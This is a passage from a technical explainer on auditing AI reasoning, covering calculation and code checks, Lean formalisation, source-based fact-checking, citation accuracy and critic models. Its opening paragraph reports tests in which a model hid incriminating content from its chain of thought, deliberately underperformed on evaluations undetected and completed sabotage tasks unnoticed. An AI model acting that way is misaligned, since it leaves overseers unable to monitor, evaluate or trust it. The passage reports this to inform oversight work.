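A model may also be able to keep things out of its chain of thought when told to. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI notes that these results come largely from tests in which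 the model was instructed to hide, and that Astra broke safety and security rules less often than Sol overall. The company also found no sign of secret messages in innocent-looking text. Even so, it concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

These findings matter more to someone looking for hidden motives than to someone deciding whether to accept an answer. Suppose the model had remembered "851 TWh" and made up the five steps afterwards. The audit would find the same errors and show that the argument as written does not support the answer. If every step had been correct, a reader could accept the conclusion however the model had reached it, just as a valid proof is still valid if its author guessed the theorem first. But a sound argument doesn't show why the model chose to argue for that conclusion, or that it will reason soundly next time.

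### Right answers reached by wrong steps

A model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning if two errors cancel out, or if it has memorized the answer and fills in the steps. Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 hard physics questions. Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 (about one in six) contained a false step. This count includes false claims that the answer didn't depend on. The labels are also uncertain, since the lead author had to settle 16 of the 24 himself.

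False steps in solutions that reach the right answer are hard for critic models to catch, and giving the models the correct answer doesn't seem to help. Yeadon and colleagues had eight critic models check solutions, first without the correct answer and then with it. Having the correct answer raised recall by 30 percentage points on solutions with a wrong answer. On the 24 solutions with a right answer and a false step, recall fell by 8 points, though the margin of error includes no change. Ling and colleagues got a similar result with four other models. In 11 of 12 comparisons, having the correct answer did not significantly change how well a model found faulty steps.

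Yeadon and colleagues then gave seven of the critics false answer keys. When the key matched a solution's wrong answer, the critics flagged the solution 66 percentage points less often than with the true key, and 39 points less often than with no key at all. When the key contradicted a sound solution, flags rose by 58 points, and in 83% of the new cases the critic marked a step in the middle of the reasoning as wrong. The critics were largely comparing the final answer with the key and, when they differed, picking a step to mark as wrong.

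An auditor who wants to know whether the steps are sound should therefore withhold any answer key until the critics have checked them. The key may also be wrong. When Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 of the physics questions, they found 16 whose official answers were incorrect or physically impossible.

Without a key, models still do poorly on this kind of error. In *EngTrace* (2025), a set of engineering problems, a model acting as judge raised 15 flags on steps behind correct answers, and an expert confirmed only seven. The judge and an automatic arithmetic check together found 36% of the flawed steps behind correct answers, with a precision of 70%.

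## Checking calculations, code and proofs by machine

A calculator gives the same result whatever answer the auditor expects, so a false answer key doesn't affect it, though one did mislead the critic models in Yeadon and colleagues' study. Programs are therefore the best checkers for the steps they can run. Someone first has to translate the step into an expression, a program or a formal statement, and a mistake in that translation can make the check unreliable.

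### From a written step to a verdict

Step 4 of the electricity example reads "Five more years of this growth gives 458 × 1.104⁵ = 851 TWh." The auditor, who may be a person or a model, runs `458 * 1.104**5` in Python and gets 751.1, not 851.

Rounding cannot explain a gap of 100 TWh. The growth rate in step 3 is rounded to 10.4%, so the unrounded rate could be anywhere from 10.35% to 10.45%. Over five years, those two rates lead to 749.4 and 752.8 TWh, and the auditor should accept any answer in that range. If the model had kept the unrounded growth rate, it would have got 749.8, and a check for exactly 751.1 would have flagged a correct step.

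| Entry in the audit record | Step 4 |
|---|---|
| Claim | 851 TWh |
| Expression | 458 × 1.104⁵ |
| Inputs | 458 from step 2 and 10.4% from step 3, neither yet compared with a source |
| Result | 751.1 TWh |
| Accepted range | 749 to 753 TWh |
| Verdict | Wrong calculation |

The verdict is right, but correcting only this step moves the answer further from the fully corrected 1,057 TWh. The wrong source figure had lowered the answer and the wrong multiplication had raised it, so the two errors partly cancelled out. A failed calculation therefore justifies rejecting the step, but the inputs still need checking before a new answer is published.

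It helps to write the program with named quantities:

```
growth = use_2025 / use_2024
use_2030 = use_2025 * growth**5
```

When someone later changes `use_2025` from 458 to 485, running the same two lines again gives 1,057. Besides "right" and "wrong", the record also needs an "unchecked" verdict for steps where the program crashes or runs out of time.

### Comparing answers that look different

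A claimed answer and the computed result are often written in different forms. A computer algebra program, which manipulates symbols by exact rules, can subtract one expression from the other and simplify. If it gets zero, as it does for (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1, the two are equal. Algebra programs can overlook conditions, though, and many will reduce ax = bx to a = b, which is valid only when x is not zero. Trying a few numbers, including special cases such as zero, catches this, since x = 0, a = 1 and b = 2 satisfy ax = bx even though a and b differ.

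A unit check converts both quantities to the same unit before comparing them. Using 751 terawatt-hours over the 8,760 hours of a year requires an average power of about 86 gigawatts. If a model wrote "751 gigawatts" for this energy use, a unit converter would report an error, because terawatt-hours measure energy and gigawatts measure power.

Feng, An and colleagues (2025), in *CoSineVerifier*, trained a small model that reads a science or mathematics question, a model's answer and a reference answer, and decides whether the two answers match. It can call Python or a unit converter before deciding. It cannot audit a chain of thought by itself, because it needs a reference answer and checks only the final result. But an auditor could use the same method to compare a step's stated result with a recalculated one.

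Feng and colleagues found that a model given a calculator was still unreliable. After initial training on examples of tool use, its verdicts were right only 76.9% of the time when it used a tool. They then trained it further with a reward of one point for a right verdict, an extra half point if it had also used a tool, and a half-point penalty for a wrong verdict without one. Accuracy with tools rose to 90.0%. However, the reward is flawed because a pointless calculation still earns the bonus if the verdict is right.

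On a hard set of 1,000 answer comparisons, the finished verifier scored 91.9%, ahead of OpenAI's much larger o3 at 88.7%. The model it started from scored 84.1% without tools, but that gap combines the effects of the tools and the training. The researchers also trained a verifier of the same size to answer in one word without tools, and it scored 85.4%. That verifier started from a slightly different model and learned from different examples, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tools either.

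### Running code

The simplest way to check a claim about what a program does is to run the program. In a preliminary experiment, Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, had DeepSeek's chat model predict the output of 135 short Python programs, reasoning step by step. They checked 1,257 claims from its reasoning. None of the 337 claims about a program's structure was wrong, but about ten of the 920 claims about a particular run were, for example because the model had miscounted the length of something or the number of times a loop repeated. Several of these errors occurred in reasoning that reached the right answer. Running the code exposed the errors, which a checker that only examined the code's structure would have missed.

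Running a program once checks it on only one input, so programmers write tests, each pairing an input with the expected output. Passing these tests doesn't prove that the program works on other inputs. For example, if a function is meant to return only primes and computes n² + n + 41, it passes a test for every n from 0 to 39 but fails at n = 40. Tests are more useful when they include unusual inputs, such as zero, an empty list or the largest value allowed. If the generator misreads the task and then writes both the program and the tests, the program can pass every test and still do the wrong job.

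### A verifier that plans its own checks

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentV-RL*, trained a model to choose which calculations to run when checking a solution. Given a problem and a solution, the model first lists the points that need checking, then checks them one at a time. When it needs a calculation, it writes a short Python program and pauses while the surrounding software runs the program and returns the output. It can do this up to three times. At the end, it reviews its findings and labels the solution true or false.

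The verifier runs this procedure twice. On the forward pass, it starts from the problem and checks whether each step is enough to establish the next. On the backward pass, it starts from the final answer and works out what would have to hold for it to be right, which can expose a condition that the solution ignored.

To test the verifier, Zhang and colleagues had another model write 128 solutions to each problem, then selected the one the verifier rated most likely to be correct. The table shows how often that solution was right. MATH500 is a set of competition problems, and Gaokao2023 comes from Chinese university entrance exams.

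| Verifier | MATH500 | Gaokao2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model (Qwen3-4B) | 72.4% | 51.9% |
| Plan-and-check verifier without Python | 77.4% | 55.1% |
| Plan-and-check verifier with Python | 79.0% | 57.4% |

Python added 1.6 and 2.3 percentage points here, and between 0.2 and 2.6 points with 32 or 64 candidate solutions. Most of the improvement came from the planning and the training. The paper's headline gain of 25.2 points is measured against a different kind of verifier, which gives a whole solution a single score and no explanation. Another verifier of that kind in the same table scored 1.6 points higher than the one used for this comparison.

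A small gain from Python is plausible because wrong numerical calculations made up only 61 of the 583 errors that Yoshida and colleagues sorted. The verifier may also have used Python too little. It ran no program in at least half of the cases it misjudged. About 10% of its calls crashed, but they crashed about as often when the final verdict was right as when it was wrong, so crashes don't explain the mistakes. The whole procedure took 2.7 times as long as a single reading by the original model.

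The researchers also tested the verifier on competitive programming problems, where it could run the submitted code. It judged 70.9% of the solutions correctly, compared with 57.1% for the original model. They did not report results without Python on these problems, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from running the code.

### When running the tool takes too long

Some scientific tools are too slow to run for every step of a chain of thought. Comparing a protein with a database, for example, often takes one to five minutes. *Sci-PRM* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a process reward model, which scores each step, to judge tool use without running the tool again. It checks whether the generator chose a suitable tool, gave it the right inputs and interpreted the output correctly.

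The training data came from nearly 18,000 solutions in which models had called real tools. The researchers labelled a call as wrong if it crashed or took more than 300 seconds. They labelled other steps by having a model continue from that point several times and counting how often it reached the known answer. These labels are imperfect, because a slow server can push a good call past the time limit and a flawed step can still lead to the right answer.

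On test questions about molecules and proteins, Sci-PRM correctly judged steps that involved tools 76% of the time, compared with 51% for the untrained model. The untrained model was most accurate, at 86% (the paper's text gives 81%), when it could run the code, but this took about 283 seconds per question, compared with less than one second for Sci-PRM. An auditor with many steps to check could use Sci-PRM to find suspicious tool calls and run the tools only for those and for the most important steps.

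Zhao and colleagues also claim that general-purpose models are much worse at judging steps with tool calls than steps without them. GPT-5-Mini's F1, a score that combines precision and recall, falls from 0.83 on steps without tool calls to 0.53 on steps with them. But the F1 of random guessing falls by nearly as much, from 0.61 to 0.35, because F1 depends on the share of steps that are correct. Much of GPT-5-Mini's drop may therefore come from a change in that share rather than any special difficulty in judging tool calls.

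### What a proof assistant guarantees

Proof assistants such as Lean provide the strongest check of these tools. The user writes a statement and its proof in a formal language, and a small core program, called the kernel, accepts the proof only if every step follows from the definitions and axioms by fixed rules. Nobody then has to check the proof line by line, but the auditor still has to confirm that it is complete, because Lean accepts "sorry" in place of a missing proof with only a warning.

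The guarantee covers only the formal statement. Lean could confirm that *if* data centres used 458 TWh of electricity in 2025 and their use grows by 10.4% a year for five years, they will use between 751 and 752 TWh in 2030. The theorem holds even though the real figure for 2025 was 485 TWh, which no proof in Lean can establish.

A formal statement can also fail to match the original sentence. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks. A system built on GPT-5.2 translated each statement into Lean without proving it, and Lean accepted 198 of the translations as well formed. Two language models, acting as judges, considered only 131 of those faithful to the original. Human reviewers examined the other 67, and a majority of the reviewers confirmed 54 as mistranslations, so at least 27% of the translations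 that Lean accepted were wrong.

One of the original statements was that any nonempty set of real square matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix, which plays the role that 1 plays for numbers. The Lean version looks like a word-for-word translation, but it loses the original's unstated assumption that the matrices have inverses. Lean's mathematics library assigns the zero matrix as a stand-in inverse to any matrix that has none, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition in the Lean version but doesn't contain the identity. The three human reviewers scored this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10, so even experts can miss such a change.

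Lean's error messages contributed to the problem. When GPT-5.2 translated the statements without any tools, Lean accepted 54 translations, and the judges rejected nine of those. When the model could see Lean's error messages and try again, Lean accepted 203 and the judges rejected 76. The feedback helped overall, since faithful translations rose from 45 to 127. But a model that keeps editing a statement until the errors disappear may change its meaning. Among runs with feedback, the judges accepted 82.9% of translations that took one or two steps and only 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24. A translation that took many repairs is therefore worth reading closely.

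### How accurate translations are now

Newer models seem to translate textbook statements much better. Zhang and colleagues gave the same statements to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with one attempt each and no tools. Lean accepted 94.3% and 96.0% of their translations, and GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83.3% of the statements for each model. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then reviewed the 54 rejections and classed only four as real mistranslations. They attributed most of the others to errors by the judge, and the rest to faulty textbook statements or a mixture of the two.

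As translations improve, a smaller share of a judge's rejections are correct, just as an audit's precision falls when the generator improves. If a judge rejects 10% of faithful translations and accepts 10% of unfaithful ones, 79% of its rejections are correct when 30% of the translations are unfaithful, but only 8% are correct when 1% are unfaithful.

The newer models' true error rate is still unknown, because nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 also helped review its own work, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training. But the evidence against GPT-5.2's grading includes formal proofs as well as other models' opinions. For nine pairs of translations that GPT-5.2 had graded differently, Lean proved that the two versions were equivalent.

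Results are much less encouraging for harder mathematics. In *SHADOWBENCH*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 178 problems at postgraduate to research level and asked models to translate each statement and proof into Lean. Lean accepted the output of the best system, built on Claude Opus 4.8, for 61.8% of the problems, but only 11.2% also passed a check of the translation's meaning.

That check uses a set of simpler theorems, called shadows, that together are equivalent to the intended theorem. For "every number divisible by 6 is divisible by 2 and by 3", one shadow would cover divisibility by 2 and another divisibility by 3. Lean tests whether the model's translation implies each shadow, and whether the shadows together imply the translation. A translation that covers only divisibility by 2 fails to imply the shadow for 3, and if a translation is stronger than the original theorem,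 the shadows fail to imply it.

The shadow check agreed with expert judgements on 98.8% of outputs, while Lean's acceptance alone agreed on 17.8%. The second figure implies that most of the outputs were unfaithful, so a rule that rejected everything would have agreed with the experts more than 80% of the time, which is still clearly worse than the shadow check. The check's main limitation is that it needs a correct formal version of the theorem to build the shadows from. It is useful for testing translators, but an auditor with a new claim usually has no such version.

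In that situation someone has to compare the formal statement with the original, which is far less work than reading the proof and is easier phrase by phrase. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) provides a test set for this task, with 4,982 links between phrases in the original and the matching parts of the formal version, each labelled for whether the meaning survived. Trying extreme cases also helps. Trying the set containing only the zero matrix would have revealed the lost condition.

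### When a check runs but misleads

A program can run without an error and compute the wrong thing. Suppose a model checks step 4 by adding 10.4% of 458 five times instead of compounding the growth. The program prints 696 TWh. If the model instead compounds the growth but loops over the years 2025 to 2030 inclusive, the program applies the growth six times and prints 829 TWh. Either program would reject the correct product, 751. With a tolerance of 3%, the second program would also accept the wrong answer, 851.

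Trying the program on an easy case before the real one exposes both mistakes. If 100 TWh grows by 10% a year for two years, the result should be 121 TWh. The program that adds the percentages instead of compounding them gives 120, and the one that counts an extra year gives about 133.

The check can also repeat the generator's error. A model that reads step 2 before it writes the program will probably copy 458 into it, and the program will confirm growth of 10.4%. A checker that sees only the question and the sources can't copy the error, but it could still misread the question in the same way as the generator.

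A model may ignore correct tool output or believe false output. Liu and Gao studied the second problem in their main experiment, which covered 11 model configurations from four companies. The models reviewed code, some with a known security flaw and some with the flaw repaired. They also received notes from an analyser, a program that examines code without running it. The researchers falsified some of the notes, either by describing a safety check that did not exist (a false assurance) or by reporting an existing check as missing (a false alarm).

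True notes hardly improved accuracy. With false assurances, a model caught up to 19 percentage points less of the flawed code than with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy and raised it for two of the configurations. DeepSeek's chat model disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers but false assurances in only 28%.

The model could have caught most of the false assurances. When the researchers asked it to check each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. Liu and Gao suggest that a warning about a missing check prompts the model to look for it, while an assurance that the check exists gives the model a reason to stop looking. This pattern was common, but one Qwen model disputed assurances slightly more often than alarms.

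Rewording the prompt did not reliably fix the problem. The best wording raised accuracy under false assurances by 18 points on the first set of code, but the gain on new code was much smaller and could have been chance. A separate call that checked every note and told the reviewer which ones the code contradicted worked better. It raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66%. A Qwen model's accuracy rose from 78% to 84%, which could also have been chance. These results come from invented notes and models that used little or no extended reasoning, so they don't show how often real tools mislead the strongest models.

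A model may be less likely to question "check passed" than any other message. For calculations, ordinary software can compare a program's output with the claim and record whether they match, so a model cannot misreport the result. Reviewers should then look at what the program computed for both the steps that passed and those that failed.

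## Checking factual steps against sources

To check a factual step, an auditor has to find a source and compare the step with it. For example, no calculation can show whether data centres used 458 or 485 TWh of electricity in 2025.

In 2023, Dhuliawala and colleagues introduced Chain-of-Verification, an early method that checks answers using only what the model learned in training. The model drafts an answer, writes questions that test the draft, answers them separately and then revises the draft. But if the model consistently gets a figure wrong, it will probably repeat the error when it answers the questions. CRITIC, which Gou and colleagues introduced the same year, lets the model use outside tools, such as a search engine, before it criticises and revises its answer. Google DeepMind's SAFE, introduced in 2024, splits a long answer into single facts, rewrites each one so that it makes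 sense alone, and judges it against the results of several Google searches.

### From a step to a verdict

Later checkers work in much the same way. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) describes a check of 170 model-written answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. A model split the answers into single claims, replaced words like "they" with the names they stood for, and wrote a search query for each claim. Software ran the searches and kept up to ten results per claim from an approved list of 1,397 web domains, including government bodies, newspapers and listed companies. Three people then judged whether the pages supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither, and recorded the web address and passage they relied on. In an automatic audit, a model makes this judgement too.

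Applied to step 2 of the electricity example, the procedure gives this record:

| Stage | Step 2 |
|---|---|
| Original text | "They used 458 TWh in 2025." |
| Self-contained claim | Data centres worldwide used 458 TWh of electricity in 2025 |
| Search query | IEA global data centre electricity consumption 2025 |
| Source | IEA, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* |
| Evidence | 485 TWh in 2025 |
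| Verdict | Contradicted |

The query leaves out the number 458 because including it would favour pages with the same mistake. The record should also give the date of the search. Niwa and colleagues found that the answers to 46% of their questions could change over time, so they gave a date for every verdict.

The corrected figure raises growth in 2025 to 16.9% and the projection for 2030 to about 1,057 TWh. The IEA's figures for 2024 and 2025 come from different publications, and a change in definition between them could look like growth, so the auditor should also confirm that both count the same kinds of facility.

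### Splitting sentences without changing their meaning

A claim can lose necessary context when a model extracts it from the surrounding text. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) gives the example of a claim about John Smith's view of government regulation that no longer specifies which regulation. A checker might find that he opposes regulating AI or healthcare and call the claim false, although the original sentence was about something else. Because the missing detail becomes apparent only after the check, the paper proposes judging a rewritten claim by whether its wording changes the verdict, instead of by whether it looks complete.

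Splitting can also remove the connection between two facts. A checker that splits "Electricity use rose because companies built more data centres" into "electricity use rose" and "companies built more data centres" can confirm both without testing whether the construction caused the rise. To prevent this, the prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) has the model identify the relationships in a sentence before splitting it. The model can also stop and report that the sentence contains no verifiable claim, or that it cannot make the sentence self-contained.

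If a checker splits a step into claims that are too small, trivial ones can hide an error. Suppose it splits step 2 into "data centres use electricity", "2025 is a year" and "data centres used 458 TWh in 2025". Two of the three claims are true, so the step scores 67%, although the only claim that matters is false. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) cites research showing that trivial claims inflate scores and that splitting helps weak checkers more than strong ones.

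A checker may also split the same text into different claims each time it runs. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, studied VeriScore, a successor to SAFE that extracts only verifiable claims and compares each with ten search results. When they ran it twice on each response, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the responses. An auditor comparing two versions of an answer should therefore look at the claims as well as the scores.

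### How well automatic checkers agree with people

Strong models judge claims fairly well when they already have the source. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), a human annotator identified 46 unsupported claims in a sample of AI search answers. Gemini 3 Flash caught all of them and GPT-5.2 missed one, and each wrongly flagged at most five of the 55 supported claims. The models agreed less with another annotator, partly because GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that this annotator accepted. Some of the disagreement therefore reflects how strictly people read a source.

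Weaker models have more trouble finding the relevant passage. Niwa and colleagues scored six models by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the three verdicts. The models scored 0.44 to 0.60 from memory alone and 0.69 to 0.77 when given the passage that settled the verdict. When they had to search for it among excerpts from up to ten pages, the weakest model's score fell to 0.46, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 still scored about 0.70. All six were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supporting details. Given a longer extract from the right page, Sonnet 5 judged 67% of the direct answers and 77% of the supporting details correctly.

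The text around a claim can also bias the judge. When Niwa and colleagues added the question and the full answer to the prompt, the share of claims that one open model labeled as supported rose from 54% to 93%, despite an instruction to judge only the claim. The two commercial models changed much less. If each claim is self-contained, the auditor can avoid this problem by leaving out the surrounding answer.

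Automatic checking is much cheaper than human checking. Niwa and colleagues spent about $7.50 per claim on their three annotators. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports that SAFE took 28 minutes and cost $0.49 to check a whole response, and that it matched the majority of three human judges on 84% of facts. A newer checker, BAFE, matched them on 89%, using one search per fact instead of SAFE's five. Many of SAFE's searches returned duplicates, and the extra results may have made the model's judgments less accurate.

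A checker's approvals can be much more accurate than its rejections, which an overall agreement rate doesn't show. Amatya and colleagues labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two human annotators agreed with each other, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. An auditor using such a checker can mostly trust its approvals but should review its rejections. Agreement may also be lower in specialised fields. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) found that VeriScore agreed with people on 69% of scientific claims. That figure may be too high because the annotators relied mainly on VeriScore's search results.

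Research reports are harder still to check, because the evidence for one sentence may be spread across several papers. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested several checkers on 621 claims from AI-written reports. The paper's own checker, DeepFact-Eval, reads the whole report for context, summarises the documents it finds, and asks follow-up questions about details the summaries left out. When both systems used GPT-4.1, DeepFact-Eval judged 83% of the claims correctly, compared with 56% for SAFE.

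Most of that difference comes from false alarms. SAFE rejected 59% of the supported claims, while DeepFact-Eval rejected only 12%. The published figures imply that both caught roughly three quarters or more of the unsupported claims. GPT-Researcher, a general research agent, accepted 99% of the supported claims but, by the same calculation, caught only about a quarter of the unsupported ones. DeepFact-Eval's extra reading cost $1.16 per claim. Checking related claims in groups of ten reduced this to $0.21, but accuracy fell to 76%.

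Human experts also struggled with these reports. Huang and colleagues hid test claims with known answers among those they gave to PhD-level specialists. Working alone, the specialists judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly. After they reviewed the verdicts and evidence of three increasingly strong checkers, their accuracy rose to 90.9%, though seeing the same claims over several rounds may also have helped. The specialists did not always defer to the checkers. On 13.3% of the test claims they kept a right answer when the checker was wrong, while on 2.8% a wrong checker misled them.

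### When the search finds nothing

A search often fails to settle a claim, and the auditor has to decide whether to count that as an error. Suppose an answer contains 100 factual claims, ten of them false, and the search gives these results:

| Search result | False claims | True claims |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted | 6 | 2 |
| No evidence, or conflicting evidence | 3 | 18 |
| Supported | 1 | 70 |

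If the auditor flags only contradicted claims, recall is 60%, the false-alarm rate is 2% and precision is 75%. Flagging the unsettled claims as well raises recall to 90%, but it also raises the false-alarm rate to 22% and lowers precision to 31%.

In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) chose to flag both groups. Their system, ReasonDiag, splits a chain of thought into sentences and searches for evidence on the factual ones. A separate program tests whether each conclusion follows from its premises. ReasonDiag displays the chain as a diagram with suspected errors in red, and users can click one to see the evidence for and against it. The researchers preferred high recall because a false alarm leads to one extra check, while a missed error may force the user to search the whole chain.

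On 1,171 sentences from 13 chains of thought, ReasonDiag had 80% recall and 31% precision. GPT-5, asked simply whether each sentence was wrong, had 66% recall and 43% precision. The results don't show how much of this difference comes from the rule on missing evidence, because the logic program also flags any small gap in the reasoning. Some users asked ReasonDiag's designers to distinguish missing evidence from contradicting evidence, which would let users look at contradictions first without losing the other warnings.

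Unsettled claims can outnumber contradicted ones. Among the 1,738 claims they could assess, Niwa and colleagues' annotators found 250 that the pages contradicted and 559 that the pages didn't settle. Under ReasonDiag's rule, an auditor would flag nearly half of all the claims. The searches had returned pages for almost all the unsettled claims, so few were unsettled for lack of search results.

Whether a claim counts as unsettled also depends on which sources the checker searches. When Amatya and colleagues checked claims in the same biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of the wider web, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points. Passages from the articles supported only two fifths of the claims that web searches had supported.

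Very recent or obscure facts are especially likely to lack evidence. For example, a search in January 2026 might find only forecasts of data-centre electricity use in 2025. The auditor should then mark a claim about that year's use as unsettled until a measured figure appears. Niwa and colleagues excluded PDF files to save their annotators from reading very long documents, but an auditor who did the same could miss official statistics published as PDFs.

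### When the source is wrong

A source can also contain the same error as the generator's answer. Suppose a news site misprints 485 TWh as 458 and ten other sites copy it. A search for the 2025 figure might find eleven pages supporting step 2 and one contradicting it, but the eleven pages are only one piece of evidence. The auditor should trace a figure back to whoever measured or calculated it, here the IEA, instead of counting pages.

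An approved list of websites keeps out anonymous pages, but a newspaper on the list can still misprint a number. The original source may also be outdated or disputed. Huang and colleagues therefore check claims against the wider research literature, not just the source a report cites.

### Citations that do not support the claim

Deep research systems are AI tools that search the web and write long reports with citations. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes citations to sources that do not exist from citations to real sources that do not support the claim. A checker can usually catch the first kind by opening the link, but has to read the source to catch the second.

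Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested citations in reports by 14 models. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the cited page supported the claim in only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of cases.

Support for the claims also fell as the models searched more. With a limit of two tool calls, such as searches, 79% of GPT-5.4's citations passed the check. With a limit of 150, only 17% did. Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate fell from 80% to 58% between the same limits. Onweller and colleagues suggest that models confuse facts from different sources when they have to combine too many.

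These pass rates may be too low. A language model made the judgements and counted uncertain support as a failure. The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including some the writer may not have meant it to cover. In *DealsFlow* (2026), two people reviewed 240 cited claims in 20 AI-written reports on possible investments and found 84% fully supported and 93% at least partly supported. Still, 14 of the 20 reports needed a correction, so most reports can contain errors even when most claims are supported.

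A report can also omit citations it should have included. *DeepTRACE* (2025) therefore uses two measures:

citation accuracy = correct citations ÷ all citations

citation thoroughness = correct citations ÷ all the correct citations the report could have made

In its example, a report has seven citations, four of them correct, so accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. The sources could have supported ten correct citations, so thoroughness is 4/10, or 40%.

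An unsupported number is often taken from the wrong place rather than made up. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined numbers in papers written by AI research agents. Of the 53 numbers that the cited results did not support, 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. A check that only searches a source for the number would miss this kind of mistake, so the auditor also has to match the year, the unit and what the number measures.

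In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced such errors through systems in which several models pass notes to one another. Components that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in at most 15% of the sentences tested. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the component that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62%. The model that assembled AI-Q's final reports introduced about 85% of the errors in those reports. Roughly 31% of that model's errors were statements its notes did not support, and the rest were citation problems, such as missing citations. The automatic method behind these figures matched human labels on 76% of 50 sentences, so the exact shares are uncertain. The share of claims supported by their citations rose by about five percentage points when the assembling model was given the original excerpts and told not to use uncited notes.

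A separate check against the source can also catch many of these errors. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), six AI systems received research papers and described how closely each matched a given question. Independent checks rejected 26 of 38 claims of a near match. When the systems checked their own claims, they rejected 21 of those 26 and kept 9 of the 12 correct ones.

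## Having a model criticise the steps

An auditor can't check every step with a calculator or a source. Even when a calculation is right and its inputs are accurate, the conclusion may not follow, or may follow only under a condition that the text leaves out. Finding such errors requires reading the argument, which the auditor can have a critic model do. The critic can be a prompted general-purpose model, a process reward model, or a model trained to write criticism.

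### Prompting a general-purpose model

The quickest way to get a critic is to give an existing model the question, the numbered steps and some instructions. An open request such as "Check this reasoning" invites a loose commentary that software can't easily process. A stricter prompt tells the critic to find the earliest mistake and return exactly one line per step, with a short note and one of three marks:

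- +1 if the step is correct and useful
- 0 if it is correct but doesn't advance the solution
- −1 if it is wrong, can't be verified, or depends on an earlier wrong step

If a line is missing or garbled, the software should record the chain as unchecked instead of guessing what the critic meant. For the electricity example, a critic that also receives the results of the calculations and searches should return these marks:

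| Step | Critic's note | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Matches the source | +1 |
| 2 | The source gives 485 TWh | −1 |
| 3 | Division is right, but it uses step 2 | −1 |
| 4 | The product is 751, and it uses step 2 | −1 |
| 5 | Uses step 4 | −1 |

These marks show the earliest mistake but not all of the later ones. Step 5 gets −1 because it depends on step 4, so an auditor can't tell from the mark that step 5 also drops a condition. The auditor can ask for two marks per step, one for the step's own reasoning and one that includes inherited errors, or correct the early errors and run the critic again.

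A prompted critic needs no training data, and an auditor can change its rules by editing a sentence or switch to a newer model when one comes out. But small changes to the rules can change many verdicts. For instance, telling the critic to mark every step it can't verify as −1 catches more errors but also causes more false alarms. The prompt should also require something the auditor can check with each −1, such as a counterexample or the missing premise.

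### Scoring steps with a process reward model

A process reward model gives each step a number instead of a written criticism. Developers need many labelled steps to train one. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people label the steps. Human labelling is expensive for hard problems. At the 15 minutes per step that Pandit and colleagues' mathematicians needed, 10,000 labels would take 2,500 hours.

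*Math-Shepherd* (2024), by Peiyi Wang and colleagues, replaced the human labels with sampled continuations, as Zhao and colleagues later did for part of Sci-PRM's training data. A model finishes the solution several times from a given step, and the results give the label:

label = continuations that reach the right answer ÷ continuations sampled

Such a label estimates how likely the model is to succeed from that point, which is not the same as whether the step is correct. The invented cases below, with eight continuations each, show how the two can differ:

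| Step | Correct? | Continuations with the right answer | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sound step in an approach that the model can rarely finish | Yes | 1 of 8 | 0.125 |
| A false remark that no later step uses | No | 7 of 8 | 0.875 |
| A false step on a yes-or-no question, followed by guessing | No | 4 of 8 | 0.5 |

False steps can get high labels in practice too. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted arithmetic errors such as "3 + 4 = 6" in the reasoning of open models. On grade-school problems, three versions of DeepSeek-R1 still gave the right final answer more than half the time, so labels based on continuations would be fairly high for many of these false steps.

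A score for likely success is useful for deciding which of several unfinished attempts to continue. It is weaker evidence that a written argument is sound, and an auditor can't tell from a score of 0.3 what to check. Multiplying the step scores to judge a whole solution also penalises longer solutions. For example, 20 steps that each score 0.95 get a total of 0.36, which is lower than the total for a single step that scores 0.5. Using the lowest step score instead avoids this penalty.

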